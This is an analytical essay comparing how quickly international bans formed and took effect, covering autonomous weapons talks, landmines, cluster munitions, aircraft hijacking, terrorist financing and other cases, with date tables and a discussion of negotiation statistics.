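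Some delegations at UN talks on autonomous weapons would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", the conference's Swiss president said in remarks reported by Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. The members would still have to agree by consensus to adopt one.

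Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty remained open. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, according to a second A News report, and urged governments to deliver what 163 states had asked for in October. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the others.

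Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots described a "watered-down mandate", and others complained that governments had merely put the problem off for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had co-sponsored the failed proposal, said "diplomats are very slow".

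Guterres's deadline, the end of 2026, will almost certainly pass without a treaty. The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, since the group now has an agreed text to build on and a date for deciding on its legal form, but the large producers keep every veto they had.

### Why this campaign has taken longer

The need for consensus does not fully explain the delay. The landmine campaign met the same obstacle in May 1996, and Canada started its own process five months later. Ninety-eight states favour a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, more than supported the Ottawa or Oslo processes at the start. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a place to negotiate one, and some former military officials also want governments to consider leaving the forum. Nobody has yet started a separate process for autonomous weapons, as Axworthy did for landmines.

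*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, compares the campaign with its predecessors and argues that campaigners copied a strategy that had worked for quite different weapons. A treaty can name landmines and soldiers can hand them in for destruction, but autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have. A drone that needs a pilot's approval for each strike might attack without it after a software change, and an inspector counting drones would see no difference.

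The campaign against autonomous weapons also began without victims. The landmine campaigners Price studied could show governments thousands of amputees, whereas this campaign had to warn about weapons that hardly existed. The blinding-laser campaign succeeded despite the same problem, but it asked armies to give up a minor weapon while keeping all their other lasers. Autonomous weapons look far more useful to the countries that lead in making them, so campaigners have found it much harder to reverse the burden of proof.

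Supporters of a treaty also disagree about whether it would be worth having without the main producers. The landmine treaty did a lot of good without them because many of its members had laid, made or sold mines. Fewer of the 98 states build advanced autonomous weapons, so a ban covering only those states would take fewer weapons out of use. But the landmine treaty also made non-members more wary of mines for a time, and a treaty among willing states could be ready years before the major powers agree to anything. The record of the 1980 convention gives little reason to expect the major powers to join if supporters wait.

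The vote counts also show a limit to Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold. More than a third of all states came to support a treaty some time ago, but the opposition has become firmer.

### The five dates

| Date | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 1986: Sweden and Switzerland raise the subject | October 1992: six organisations found the campaign | November 2003: campaigners form a coalition | 2012–13: Human Rights Watch's call and the launch of Stop Killer Robots |
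| Trigger | September 1995: the United States renounces the weapon | October 1996: Axworthy's invitation | November 2006: the Review Conference fails after the war in Lebanon | None yet |
| First binding text | October 1995 | September 1997, signed in December | May 2008, signed in December | None |
| Entry into force | July 1998 | March 1999 | August 2010 | None |
| Working enforcement | Untested: almost no reported use, and no inspectors | 2003 for the first members' stocks; not yet for the powers outside | 2018 for the first members' stocks; not yet for the powers outside | None |

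For landmines and cluster munitions, working enforcement counts as starting at the deadline for the first members to destroy their stocks, because an army without stocks cannot easily go back to using the weapon. The landmine treaty reached that point ten years and five months after the campaign began and six years and five months after Axworthy's invitation, so it gets one "yes", for enforcement within ten years of the trigger. The cluster munitions treaty took almost fifteen years from the start of its campaign and almost twelve from its trigger, so it gets none.

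The answers look better if the endpoint is the date the treaties took effect, when members had to stop using the weapons. The landmine and cluster munition treaties both took effect within ten years of the start of the campaign and within five years of the trigger. The ban on blinding lasers also took effect within five years of the trigger, but almost twelve years after the start. None of the three took effect within two years, although governments wrote two of them in under sixteen months and the third in a few weeks.

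All these "yes" answers for landmines and cluster munitions depend on leaving out the states with some of the largest stocks. If Russia, China and the United States count among the states that matter most, both treaties get six "no" answers.

Autonomous weapons have already failed all three tests measured from the start of the campaign. The tests measured from the trigger cannot begin, because the convention's members have so far refused even to call their talks a negotiation.

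## Rules made in an emergency: aircraft hijacking and terrorist financing

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve years without agreeing on a rule, but they acted much faster on aircraft hijacking and terrorist financing. In 1970 they adopted a treaty against hijacking, 27 months after the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, took up the problem. In 2001 the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September. These two bans seem the most likely to have become working law within a few years.

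### The hijacking wave and the treaties, 1962 to 1971

Hijackings were rare until the late 1960s. The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a legal guide for member governments, counts 67 from 1930 to 1967, 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. Most people who hijacked American aircraft wanted to go to Cuba. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) lists 103 successful hijackings of US aircraft from 1961 to early 1975, of which 86 ended in Cuba.

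The Tokyo Convention of 1963 already addressed hijacking, but weakly. It mainly settled which country could prosecute crimes committed on board an aircraft. A clause that grew out of a 1962 proposal by the United States and Venezuela obliged states to help the captain regain control, let the passengers continue their journey and return the aircraft, but it did not require them to punish the hijacker. The convention came into force only in December 1969, more than six years after its adoption.

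In September 1968 ICAO's assembly asked for a study of how to prevent hijacking. A subcommittee from thirteen states drafted a new convention in 1969, ICAO's legal committee revised it in early 1970, and governments planned a conference at The Hague for that December.

On 6 September 1970, members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized three airliners bound for New York and failed to take a fourth. They forced two to land on a desert airstrip in Jordan and blew up the third, a Pan Am jumbo jet, in Cairo. Three days later a sympathiser hijacked a British airliner to the same airstrip. Governments adopted the Hague Convention on 16 December, but they had scheduled the conference before the hijackings, so the treaty took more than three months to produce. In October 1970 a British minister told Parliament that the conference arrangements could not be changed, although rapid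 agreement had become more important (Hansard, 1970).

The September hijackings did increase the pressure. The Security Council called on states to take all possible legal steps, and the United States brought its own proposals to a special meeting of ICAO's council. The State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings*, a guide to declassified documents, shows that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, also asked officials for a list of uncooperative countries and possible sanctions against them. Seventy-seven states attended the conference. The convention needed only ten ratifications and came into force on 14 October 1971.

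### What the Hague Convention requires

The Hague Convention defines hijacking as a crime and obliges its members to punish it severely. Suppose a gunman seizes a Swedish airliner between Rome and Athens and makes the pilot land in a third country. Sweden must be able to try him because the aircraft is registered there, and so must the country where he lands. If he flees to Portugal, then Portugal, like any other member state, must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

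The convention still had gaps. Prosecutors could decide that the evidence was too thin. An accomplice who smuggled the pistol aboard but stayed on the ground fell outside its definition of the crime. Most importantly, it did not bind states that had not joined. In 1972 hijackers took two American airliners to Algiers, one of them with $500,000 in ransom. Algeria did not join until October 1995, according to *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

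Governments had outlawed hijacking quickly, but they would not accept penalties for themselves when the United States pressed for a further treaty to punish states that sheltered hijackers. The international pilots' federation called for a worldwide 24-hour stoppage on 19 June 1972 in support of action. ICAO's *Legal Instruments related to Aviation Security* records that a subcommittee met 21 times in Washington that September without agreeing, and that a conference in Rome a year later also failed.

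### Which measures cut the number of hijackings

The table combines the Federal Aviation Administration's figures for American aircraft with figures for foreign airliners from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011). The foreign figures start in 1970. A hijacking counts as successful if the hijacker controlled the flight and reached his goal. The Cuban column includes private planes and is calculated from the agency's totals and its list of other destinations.

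| Year | Attempts on US airliners | Successful | US aircraft taken to Cuba | Attempts on foreign airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 17 | 13 | 18 | – |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 | 31 | – |
| 1970 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| 1971 | 25 | 11 | 10 | 30 |
| 1972 | 27 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1974 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

The Hague Convention can explain little of this. ICAO attributes a "considerable reduction" in 1971 to its own work and that of its members, but the convention was in force for only the last eleven weeks of that year and had few parties. In 1972, its first full year, the numbers did not fall. ICAO attributes the later decline to tougher airport rules and bilateral agreements. Some governments may have tightened their laws before they ratified, but nobody has measured how much that helped.

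American hijackings fell sharply in 1973, when three measures took effect within six weeks. Airports installed metal detectors in January, the government required police at every passenger checkpoint from 5 February, and the United States and Cuba agreed on 15 February to return or prosecute hijackers. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined 826 attempts from 1947 to 1985 and estimated how policies changed the rate of new attempts. They had to test the three 1973 measures together, and estimated that the rate fell by about 80% for flights leaving American airports (a coefficient of −1.598, where e^−1.598 ≈ 0.20) and by 48% for flights leaving other countries.

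Screening was probably the most important of the three. The agreement with Cuba could not have deterred the hijackers who by 1972 were demanding ransom and parachuting out over the United States. They were imitating a man known as D. B. Cooper, who had escaped with $200,000 in November 1971. William Landes estimated, in an earlier analysis that Dugan and colleagues summarise, that without mandatory screening and a higher chance of arrest there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the eleven that took place.

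Looser screening rules had already failed. From early 1972, airlines had to check passengers by at least one method of their choice, such as a behavioural profile or a search, but Dugan and colleagues found no resulting fall in American hijackings. Only 30% of attempts succeeded in 1972, down from 82% in 1969, but hijackers kept trying until airports searched everyone.

The agreement with Cuba took longer than the Hague Convention and probably mattered less. The two governments had no diplomatic relations and negotiated through the Swiss and Czech embassies. At least eight months before the signing, Kissinger asked Nixon to approve a draft text, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The agreement was to last five years and let both countries grant asylum in some cases that involved no ransom or injury, according to the State Department's *Memorandum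 From Serban*. Successful hijackings to Cuba had already fallen from 31 in 1969 to 6 in 1972, although *Plane Hijackings Between Cuba and the United States*, a history of the talks, credits the agreement with significantly curbing hijackings.

Cuba's own law against hijacking, which Dugan and colleagues date to October 1970, may explain part of that fall, though much of it came earlier that year. Fidel Castro denounced the agreement in October 1976 after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner, but American hijackings stayed low for the next two years because the metal detectors remained. Cuban cooperation still mattered at times. In 1980, Cuban refugees who wanted to go home hijacked a string of American airliners, and the wave subsided after Cuba sent two hijackers back to the United States for trial.

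Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies had no effect on hijackings by terrorists, but their evidence for this is weak. They estimate that the 1973 measures reduced those hijackings by 47%. This estimate is not statistically significant with only 123 cases, but it also does not differ reliably from the estimated effect on other hijackings.

Outside the United States, enforcement took much longer. ICAO adopted worldwide security standards in 1974, but hijackers tried to seize 39 foreign airliners in 1990 and 31 in 1993. Nobody hijacked an aircraft in the United States from 1992 to 2000, but nineteen men hijacked four on September 11, 2001. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* attributes the later worldwide decline to reinforced cockpit doors and stricter searches.

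### Terrorist financing before and after 11 September 2001

The UN General Assembly called on states in December 1996 to prevent the financing of terrorists. France proposed a treaty in 1998, and the Assembly adopted the Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism in December 1999. The convention makes it a crime to give or collect money for terrorist attacks, even if no attack follows. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect, and by 11 September 2001 it had four, from Botswana, Britain, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan.

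On 28 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted only minutes. The United States had drafted it, and the core of its financing offence came from the 1999 convention. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* (2001) "Decides that all States shall" suppress terrorist financing, criminalise it and freeze terrorists' assets. Other clauses cover safe havens, border controls and information exchange.

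These duties needed no ratification because states agree when they join the UN, under Article 25 of its Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII of the Charter allows the Council to decide that something threatens international peace and to order measures in response. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, considers the use of Chapter VII perhaps the most important feature of the resolution.

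A government that had refused to sign the 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention had no duty under it on 27 September 2001. The next day, Security Council Resolution 1373 required that government to criminalise much the same conduct, with no option to attach a reservation or withdraw. However, nobody could be prosecuted under the resolution itself. The country's parliament still had to pass a law, and its police and banks had to apply it.

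### The objection that the Council was legislating

Many international lawyers objected that the Council had exceeded its role. Its earlier sanctions had dealt with particular situations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and could be lifted once the situation ended. Resolution 1373 imposed general rules on every country with no end date, as a legislature would. It also took rules from a treaty that most states had not accepted, so fifteen governments had in effect bound the rest without their consent. The resolution doesn't define terrorism, which made it easier for governments to use the new laws against political opponents.

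Defenders reply that the Charter sets few limits on what the Council may treat as a threat, and that governments showed their acceptance by reporting on their compliance. But those reports are limited evidence of acceptance, since few governments wanted to defy the Council weeks after the attacks. When the Council used the same method in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, its members negotiated for months and many other states complained that they had not consented.

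The method also requires all five permanent members to agree. In 2001 each of them wanted a rule against terrorist financing, and none had to give up anything it valued.

### How many states changed their laws

Resolution 1373 created a committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor compliance and called on states to report to it within 90 days (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). Within about two years, every UN member had sent at least one report. The committee replied with questions and arranged technical help, but it could not punish anyone. The reports also showed only what governments claimed to have done.

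Ratifications are a better measure of the speed. The attacks and the resolution led nearly all states to join the 1999 convention, which had been neglected until then. It came into force in April 2002, had more than 100 parties by the end of 2004 and has about 190 today.

The pressure to pass adequate laws came largely from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries had founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It already had written standards, a blacklist, and a system in which members inspected one another's laws. In October 2001 it added eight recommendations on terrorist financing, and its members committed to comply by June 2002. The task force is not a treaty body and cannot fine a country, but banks do extra checks on customers in a blacklisted country and may stop dealing with them. This makes trade and borrowing more expensive, which gives the government a reason to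 change its law. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that blacklisted countries were more likely than others to adopt laws that met the standard on terrorist financing.

By 2015 nearly all of the 194 jurisdictions that the task force surveyed for the G20 had made terrorist financing a crime, but only 33 had obtained a conviction. Some countries may have had no cases to prosecute, but many had probably passed the law to satisfy the task force and done little to enforce it.

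The effect on terrorists is harder to judge because nobody can count hidden payments the way they can count hijacked aircraft. Governments froze a little over $100 million in the first year, most of it in the first few months, while they worked through lists of known names. Attacks are also cheap. The American commission on the 2001 attacks put their cost at $400,000 to $500,000, and the British government estimated that the London bombings of 2005 cost less than £8,000. The Islamic State later raised hundreds of millions of dollars from oil and taxes in territory it controlled, largely beyond the reach of bank controls.

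### The Chernobyl convention

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the accident, IAEA members adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. It needed the consent of three states, which it received that day, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

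The early notification convention was faster to form than the Hague Convention by any count, but it bans nothing. A state whose reactor may contaminate another country must report the time, place and nature of the accident, along with the data others need to assess it. It may go on running the same kind of reactor. Reporting an accident causes a government some embarrassment, but that is much easier to accept than giving up a weapon or an industry. Negotiators could also build on the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines on reporting accidents, published the year before. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties.

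### The five dates

| Date | Aircraft hijacking | Terrorist financing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | 1962: the United States and Venezuela propose rules on hijacking | December 1996: the General Assembly calls on states to prevent it |
| Trigger | September 1968: ICAO responds to the wave | September 2001: the attacks on the United States |
| First binding text | December 1970 | December 1999 as a treaty; September 2001 for all states |
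| Entry into force | October 1971 | September 2001 for the resolution; April 2002 for the treaty |
| Working enforcement | 1973 in the United States; after 2001 in most other countries | About 2002 for known suspects' accounts in the main financial centres; not yet for money outside the banks |

In the United States, enforcement against hijacking came four years and five months after the trigger, which is within the five-year and ten-year limits but not the two-year limit. Counted from 1962, it came a few months after the ten-year limit. American airport rules did more than the treaty to bring enforcement within the five-year and ten-year limits. If the endpoint is enforcement in most countries, hijacking misses all three limits from either starting date.

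If the endpoint is 2002, a generous choice, the ban on terrorist financing was working within two years of the trigger and ten years of the start. That gives four "yes" answers. But at that time banks were freezing the accounts of people already on a list, and governments could do little to find anyone else. If the ban must also reach money that moves in cash, through informal dealers or through territory that armed groups control, it gets six "no" answers.

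## What shortened the path and what lengthened it

The table below lists the dates of the thirteen separate bans in the seven cases. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is years from the start of the campaign and the second is years from the trigger.

Enforcement has two columns because most bans worked for some states or actors long before they worked for the rest, if they ever did. The "Partial" column uses the more generous endpoint for each case, such as American airports for hijacking. The "Full" column requires enforcement against all the states and actors that matter most. The answers in the last two columns use the partial endpoint. The binding text is the ban on the weapons themselves for chemical and biological weapons, the full ban of 1990 for CFCs, and the Security Council's resolution for terrorist financing.

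| Ban | Binding text | Entry into force | Partial enforcement | Full enforcement | Within 2, 5, 10 years of the campaign? | Within 2, 5, 10 years of the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | 30 / 3 | No single date | 64 / 37 | 80 / 53 | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| Narcotics | 38 / 3 | 46 / 11 | 60 / 25 | Not yet | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| Chemical weapons | 94 / 9 | 98 / 13 | 98 / 13 | Not yet | No, no, no | No, no, no |
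| Biological weapons | 47 / 2.5 | 50 / 5.5 | Not yet | Not yet | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | 9.5 / 1 | 9.5 / 1 | 9.5 / 1 | 26 / 18 | No, no, yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 10 / 3 | 12 / 4.5 | 19 / 12 | Not yet | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| CFCs | 16 / 5 | 17 / 6 | 22 / 10.5 | 36 / 25 | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| Blinding lasers | 9 / under 1 | 12 / 3 | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
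| Landmines | 5 / 1 | 6.5 / 2.5 | 10.5 / 6.5 | Not yet | No, no, no | No, no, yes |
| Cluster munitions | 4.5 / 1.5 | 7 / 4 | 15 / 12 | Not yet | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| Autonomous weapons | None after 14 | None | None | None | No, no, no | No trigger yet |
| Aircraft hijacking | 8 / 2.5 | 9 / 3 | 10.5 / 4.5 | Over 39 / over 33 | No, no, no | No, yes, yes |
| Terrorist financing | 5 / under 1 | 5 / under 1 | 5.5 / under 1 | Not yet | No, no, yes | Yes, yes, yes |

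Of the 69 answered questions, 11 have a "yes", and these belong to four bans. With the full endpoint, none has a "yes".

Writing the text was rarely the slow part. Most of the time went into getting governments to negotiate seriously, and then into making the ban work. Among the twelve bans that have a text, the median time from trigger to text is two and a half years, and the median from the start of the campaign to the text is about ten years.

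### A powerful sponsor

For *Evolution of Treaties*, a Secure World Foundation study, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts about how arms control treaties come about. He concludes that a large state's sponsorship is hugely important in most cases, above all for weapons of mass destruction. The bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons support this conclusion, since both texts came soon after the United States decided to renounce the weapon.

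A dominant power's support brought quick results mainly when other governments had little to lose. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but it took fifty-three years to end the slave trade after it began seeking a universal ban. In 1973 the United States failed to get a treaty to punish states that sheltered hijackers, and it later failed to stop the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

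When a ban needed the consent of a reluctant power, it usually had to wait until that power agreed. The Soviet Union held up the ban on chemical weapons this way, and the United States held up searches of slave ships flying its flag.

### Shocks, including two that led to no ban

Bennett finds that arms control treaties are "overwhelmingly reactive", following a disaster or an imminent threat. The ozone hole, the Cuban missile crisis, the war in Lebanon and the attacks of 11 September fit this pattern. The blinding laser ban is an exception because hardly anyone had been hurt, and so is the biological weapons treaty, which followed a change in American policy.

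Some shocks produced much less than a working ban. The gas attacks of the First World War led only to a ban on use, and the hijackings of September 1970 added urgency to a conference that governments had already scheduled.

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 are the clearest example of a shock that did not lead to a ban. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. In June the United States offered to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs, but only after inspections and penalties that no country could veto were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

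*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an article on AI governance, traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after the bombings, and its safeguards did not cover existing arsenals.

A recent strike bears on the talks about autonomous weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation, which found that a likely cause was that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, had relied on old data that still listed the school as a military compound.

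Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, governments in Geneva would not agree to use the word "negotiate". The strike may still prove to be a trigger, since triggers are often clear only in hindsight. But it is an awkward case for the campaign to ban weapons that choose their own targets, because people took part in the decision to strike and such a ban might not have covered it.

### Drafts and institutions already in place

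After 11 September, the Security Council could copy its terrorist-financing offence from a treaty finished in 1999. The Moscow negotiators of 1963 worked from a year-old draft, and the Geneva Protocol reused a clause from 1922. According to Bennett's interviewees, officials and scientists often settle definitions and ways of checking compliance years or decades ahead, then wait for the politics to change.

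Existing institutions also sped up implementation after treaties were signed. Syria's declared chemical weapons left the country within ten months of the Ghouta attack because a treaty and an inspectorate already existed. The narcotics limits of 1931 took effect quickly because the Permanent Central Board was already collecting trade figures.

In trade talks, groundwork seems to affect whether negotiations begin more than how long they last. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, analysed 198 trade agreement negotiations since 1990. Countries were more likely to start talks with partners whose earlier agreements contained the same provisions as their own. Once talks had begun, differences between the two sides' usual terms did not lengthen them. Democracies finished faster than autocracies, except when a deal went beyond their existing commitments on about a fifth or more of its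 provisions. Weapons bans differ from trade agreements, but bans that closely resembled earlier rules also moved quickly.

An institution can also slow a ban, as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has done for autonomous weapons and the League's opium committee did for narcotics.

### How many governments could say no

Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* According to VoxEU's short account of the research, *Why do trade negotiations take so long?*, the talks lasted 28 months on average and took significantly longer when more countries took part, especially countries from different regions. Worldwide trade rounds show the same pattern. The first, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about half a year, while the Doha round had been running for more than a decade when Moser and Rose wrote.

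The test ban and the 1912 opium convention fit the pattern that treaties form faster when fewer governments must agree. Only three governments had to ratify the test ban, while any of forty-six could hold up the opium convention. The landmine treaty formed quickly despite having many participants, with 122 governments signing it fourteen months after Canada's invitation. Chemical weapons negotiations were slow even though two governments mattered far more than the rest, and those two argued about inspections for fifteen years.

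The speed of a negotiation depends more on how many governments can block the text than on how many take part. Canada's process had many participants, but none had a veto. Wan and colleagues attribute the speed of Norway's similar process to voting, a deadline, a goal agreed in advance and the inclusion of campaigners. The Security Council can also bind governments that have not agreed.

### What compliance cost

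Prohibitions formed faster when the parties had alternatives to what they were giving up. CFC producers had substitutes to sell, the three test ban powers could still test underground, and armies that gave up blinding lasers still had rifles. Opium and the slave trade took longer to prohibit. Opium supplied a large share of colonial revenue, and the slave trade grew more profitable while Britain was trying to suppress it.

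Bennett finds that, outside the nuclear field, governments have mostly restricted weapons that were close to obsolete compared with the alternatives. This helps explain why bans can weaken later. He uses "re-strategisation" for what happens when a weapon becomes useful again, citing landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine.

Countries did not always comply with bans that seemed to require little sacrifice, because governments can disagree about how useful a weapon is. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States thought it could do without the weapons, while the Soviet Union expanded its programme.

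The cost of complying can also change once governments prepare a ban. When DuPont expected limits on CFCs, for instance, it resumed work on substitutes it had shelved. An industry's claim early in a campaign that no alternative exists is therefore weak evidence. But a ban doesn't always produce a substitute, as the difficulty of replacing methyl bromide shows.

### Checking from a distance

Bennett's interviewees often described verification as the hardest part of an arms control treaty. Verification systems are expensive and intrusive, and can take decades to build. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight, not even a duty to consult. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

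Countries could check compliance with the partial test ban by measuring the air, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Air measurements later exposed illegal CFC-11 production too. Outsiders could not check compliance with a full test ban or the chemical weapons treaty from a distance, and disputes over inspectors delayed both for decades.

Inspections can also threaten trade secrets. The United States rejected a method of verifying the biological weapons ban partly to protect companies' proprietary information, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). But companies don't always resist inspections. The chemical industry had accepted inspectors a decade earlier, after helping to design the procedures.

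Easy detection did not always lead to enforcement. A hijacking is obvious, but Algeria could still shelter the hijackers. British captains could often recognise a slave ship and had to let it go because of its flag. Distant monitoring helped most when the states that detected a violation could also respond to it, as the nuclear powers could by resuming their own tests.

### What the fast texts left out

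Ten of the twelve texts came within about three years of the trigger, and each left out something important. The 1817 treaties on the slave trade covered only two foreign flags. The opium convention gave no firm deadlines. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, the test ban allows underground explosions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The laser protocol covers only weapons designed to blind. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties do not bind the largest military powers. The hijacking treaty has no penalties for states that shelter hijackers, and the resolution on terrorist financing does not define terrorism.

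The two texts that took longer, on chemical weapons and CFCs, are the most thorough of the twelve. Even on CFCs, governments had a partial text within two and a half years.

This pattern needs some caution, since every treaty leaves something out. The Montreal Protocol, for example, exempts chemicals used as ingredients. But in most of the ten fast texts, the missing part, such as inspections inside the Soviet Union, had blocked agreement or would have.

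Governments sometimes later added restrictions that they had left out of a first treaty. The Montreal Protocol's members could do this by vote, but a single refusal kept the test ban from covering underground explosions. A narrow first treaty therefore did the least harm when its rules let members strengthen it without unanimous consent.

### What the statistics on treaty talks measure

The largest studies of how long treaties take to negotiate cover all subjects, and most of the agreements in them are not bans. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements that records how long each took to negotiate, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) used data on 168 agreements to test whether the length of negotiations depended on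 the number of parties, the intended duration of the agreement, and the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations.

Simonelli found that when an intergovernmental organisation rather than a state made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. ICAO's role in drafting the hijacking treaty loosely fits the finding on other subjects, if hijacking counts as a question of air transport rather than security. None of the thirteen bans cleanly tests the finding on security.

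*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) reports a larger effect in a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements without a fixed end date took governments twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements and those with an end date.

Governments negotiate longer over lasting terms because winning them is worth more. Suppose two governments disagree over a clause worth $1 million a year to whichever side wins it, and each month without an agreement costs each of them $1 million. If the agreement will last five years, the clause is worth $5 million, so holding out for more than five months would cost more than the clause is worth. If it will last fifty years, the clause is worth $50 million, and holding out for four years can pay. Governments may also put end dates mainly on agreements about easier subjects,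 which would explain part of the difference in negotiating time.

Bans are usually meant to be permanent, so they tend to fall in the slower group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception, because its members first agreed to it for twenty-five years and made it permanent in 1995. The nuclear powers' moratorium of 1958 was quicker because it rested on promises alone, but it collapsed within three years. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff describe this as a choice between a shorter negotiation and an agreement that may last longer.

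*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Oliver Guest, 2023) reports that Simonelli's agreements took an average of 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature. That is close to the thirteen bans' median of two and a half years from trigger to text. But Simonelli's measure understates how long a ban takes because it leaves out the campaign that persuades governments to make a proposal. For landmines, it would run from the draft Austria supplied after Canada's invitation in October 1996 to the signing in December 1997. That is little more than one of the ten and a half years between the founding of the campaign and the first deadline for destroying stocks.

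It also leaves out ratification. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines why states sign arms control agreements but don't ratify them. Its database lists 33 states that had signed the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, although more recent UN records put the number at 25. The number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures and whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral made no statistically significant difference to ratification. If anything, states were slightly more likely to ratify agreements with stricter checks.

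Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, but they infer this from individual cases and earlier research, not from their data. The chemical weapons treaty took four years to enter into force, about twice as long as most people had expected, according to Bennett. Enforcement comes later still, and Simonelli's figures don't include it either.

These averages also leave out failed talks. *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs* (Konken and Lee, 2020) counts them for trade and investment agreements. The United States concluded 16 trade agreements and failed to conclude 18, while Canada had 15 of each. About a third of their talks on investment treaties also failed. Together, the failed negotiations took 1,137 months, or almost 95 years. Governments had chosen to start these talks, usually with friendly partners, so the failure rate for proposed weapons bans could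 well be higher.

### Which cases people remember

*Architecture Without an Architect?* cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that swift action is sometimes possible. The protocol is a popular example because it succeeded, and people seldom ask how many environmental proposals from the same period failed.

Studies that look for the causes of success are often biased toward successful cases. Bennett identified 35 arms control treaties and examined ten closely, choosing them partly for their many members, good compliance and reduction of harm. This is a sensible way to learn how good treaties get made, but it can't show how often similar efforts fail.

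If a hundred shocking events lead to five bans, someone who studies only the bans will find a shock behind every one and may conclude that shocks produce bans, although ninety-five of the shocks did not. The same mistake is possible with sponsors, institutions and drafts written in advance. Governments have wanted for decades to negotiate a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. It has support from large states, a standing conference and plenty of technical preparation, but still no agreed text.

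The thirteen bans are not independent trials. Norway copied Canada's method, the chemical weapons treaty grew out of a promise in the biological one, and the same few governments appear in almost every case. The sample also deliberately includes both slow and fast cases. Eleven "yes" answers out of 69 therefore do not mean that a new ban has a 16% chance of working in time.

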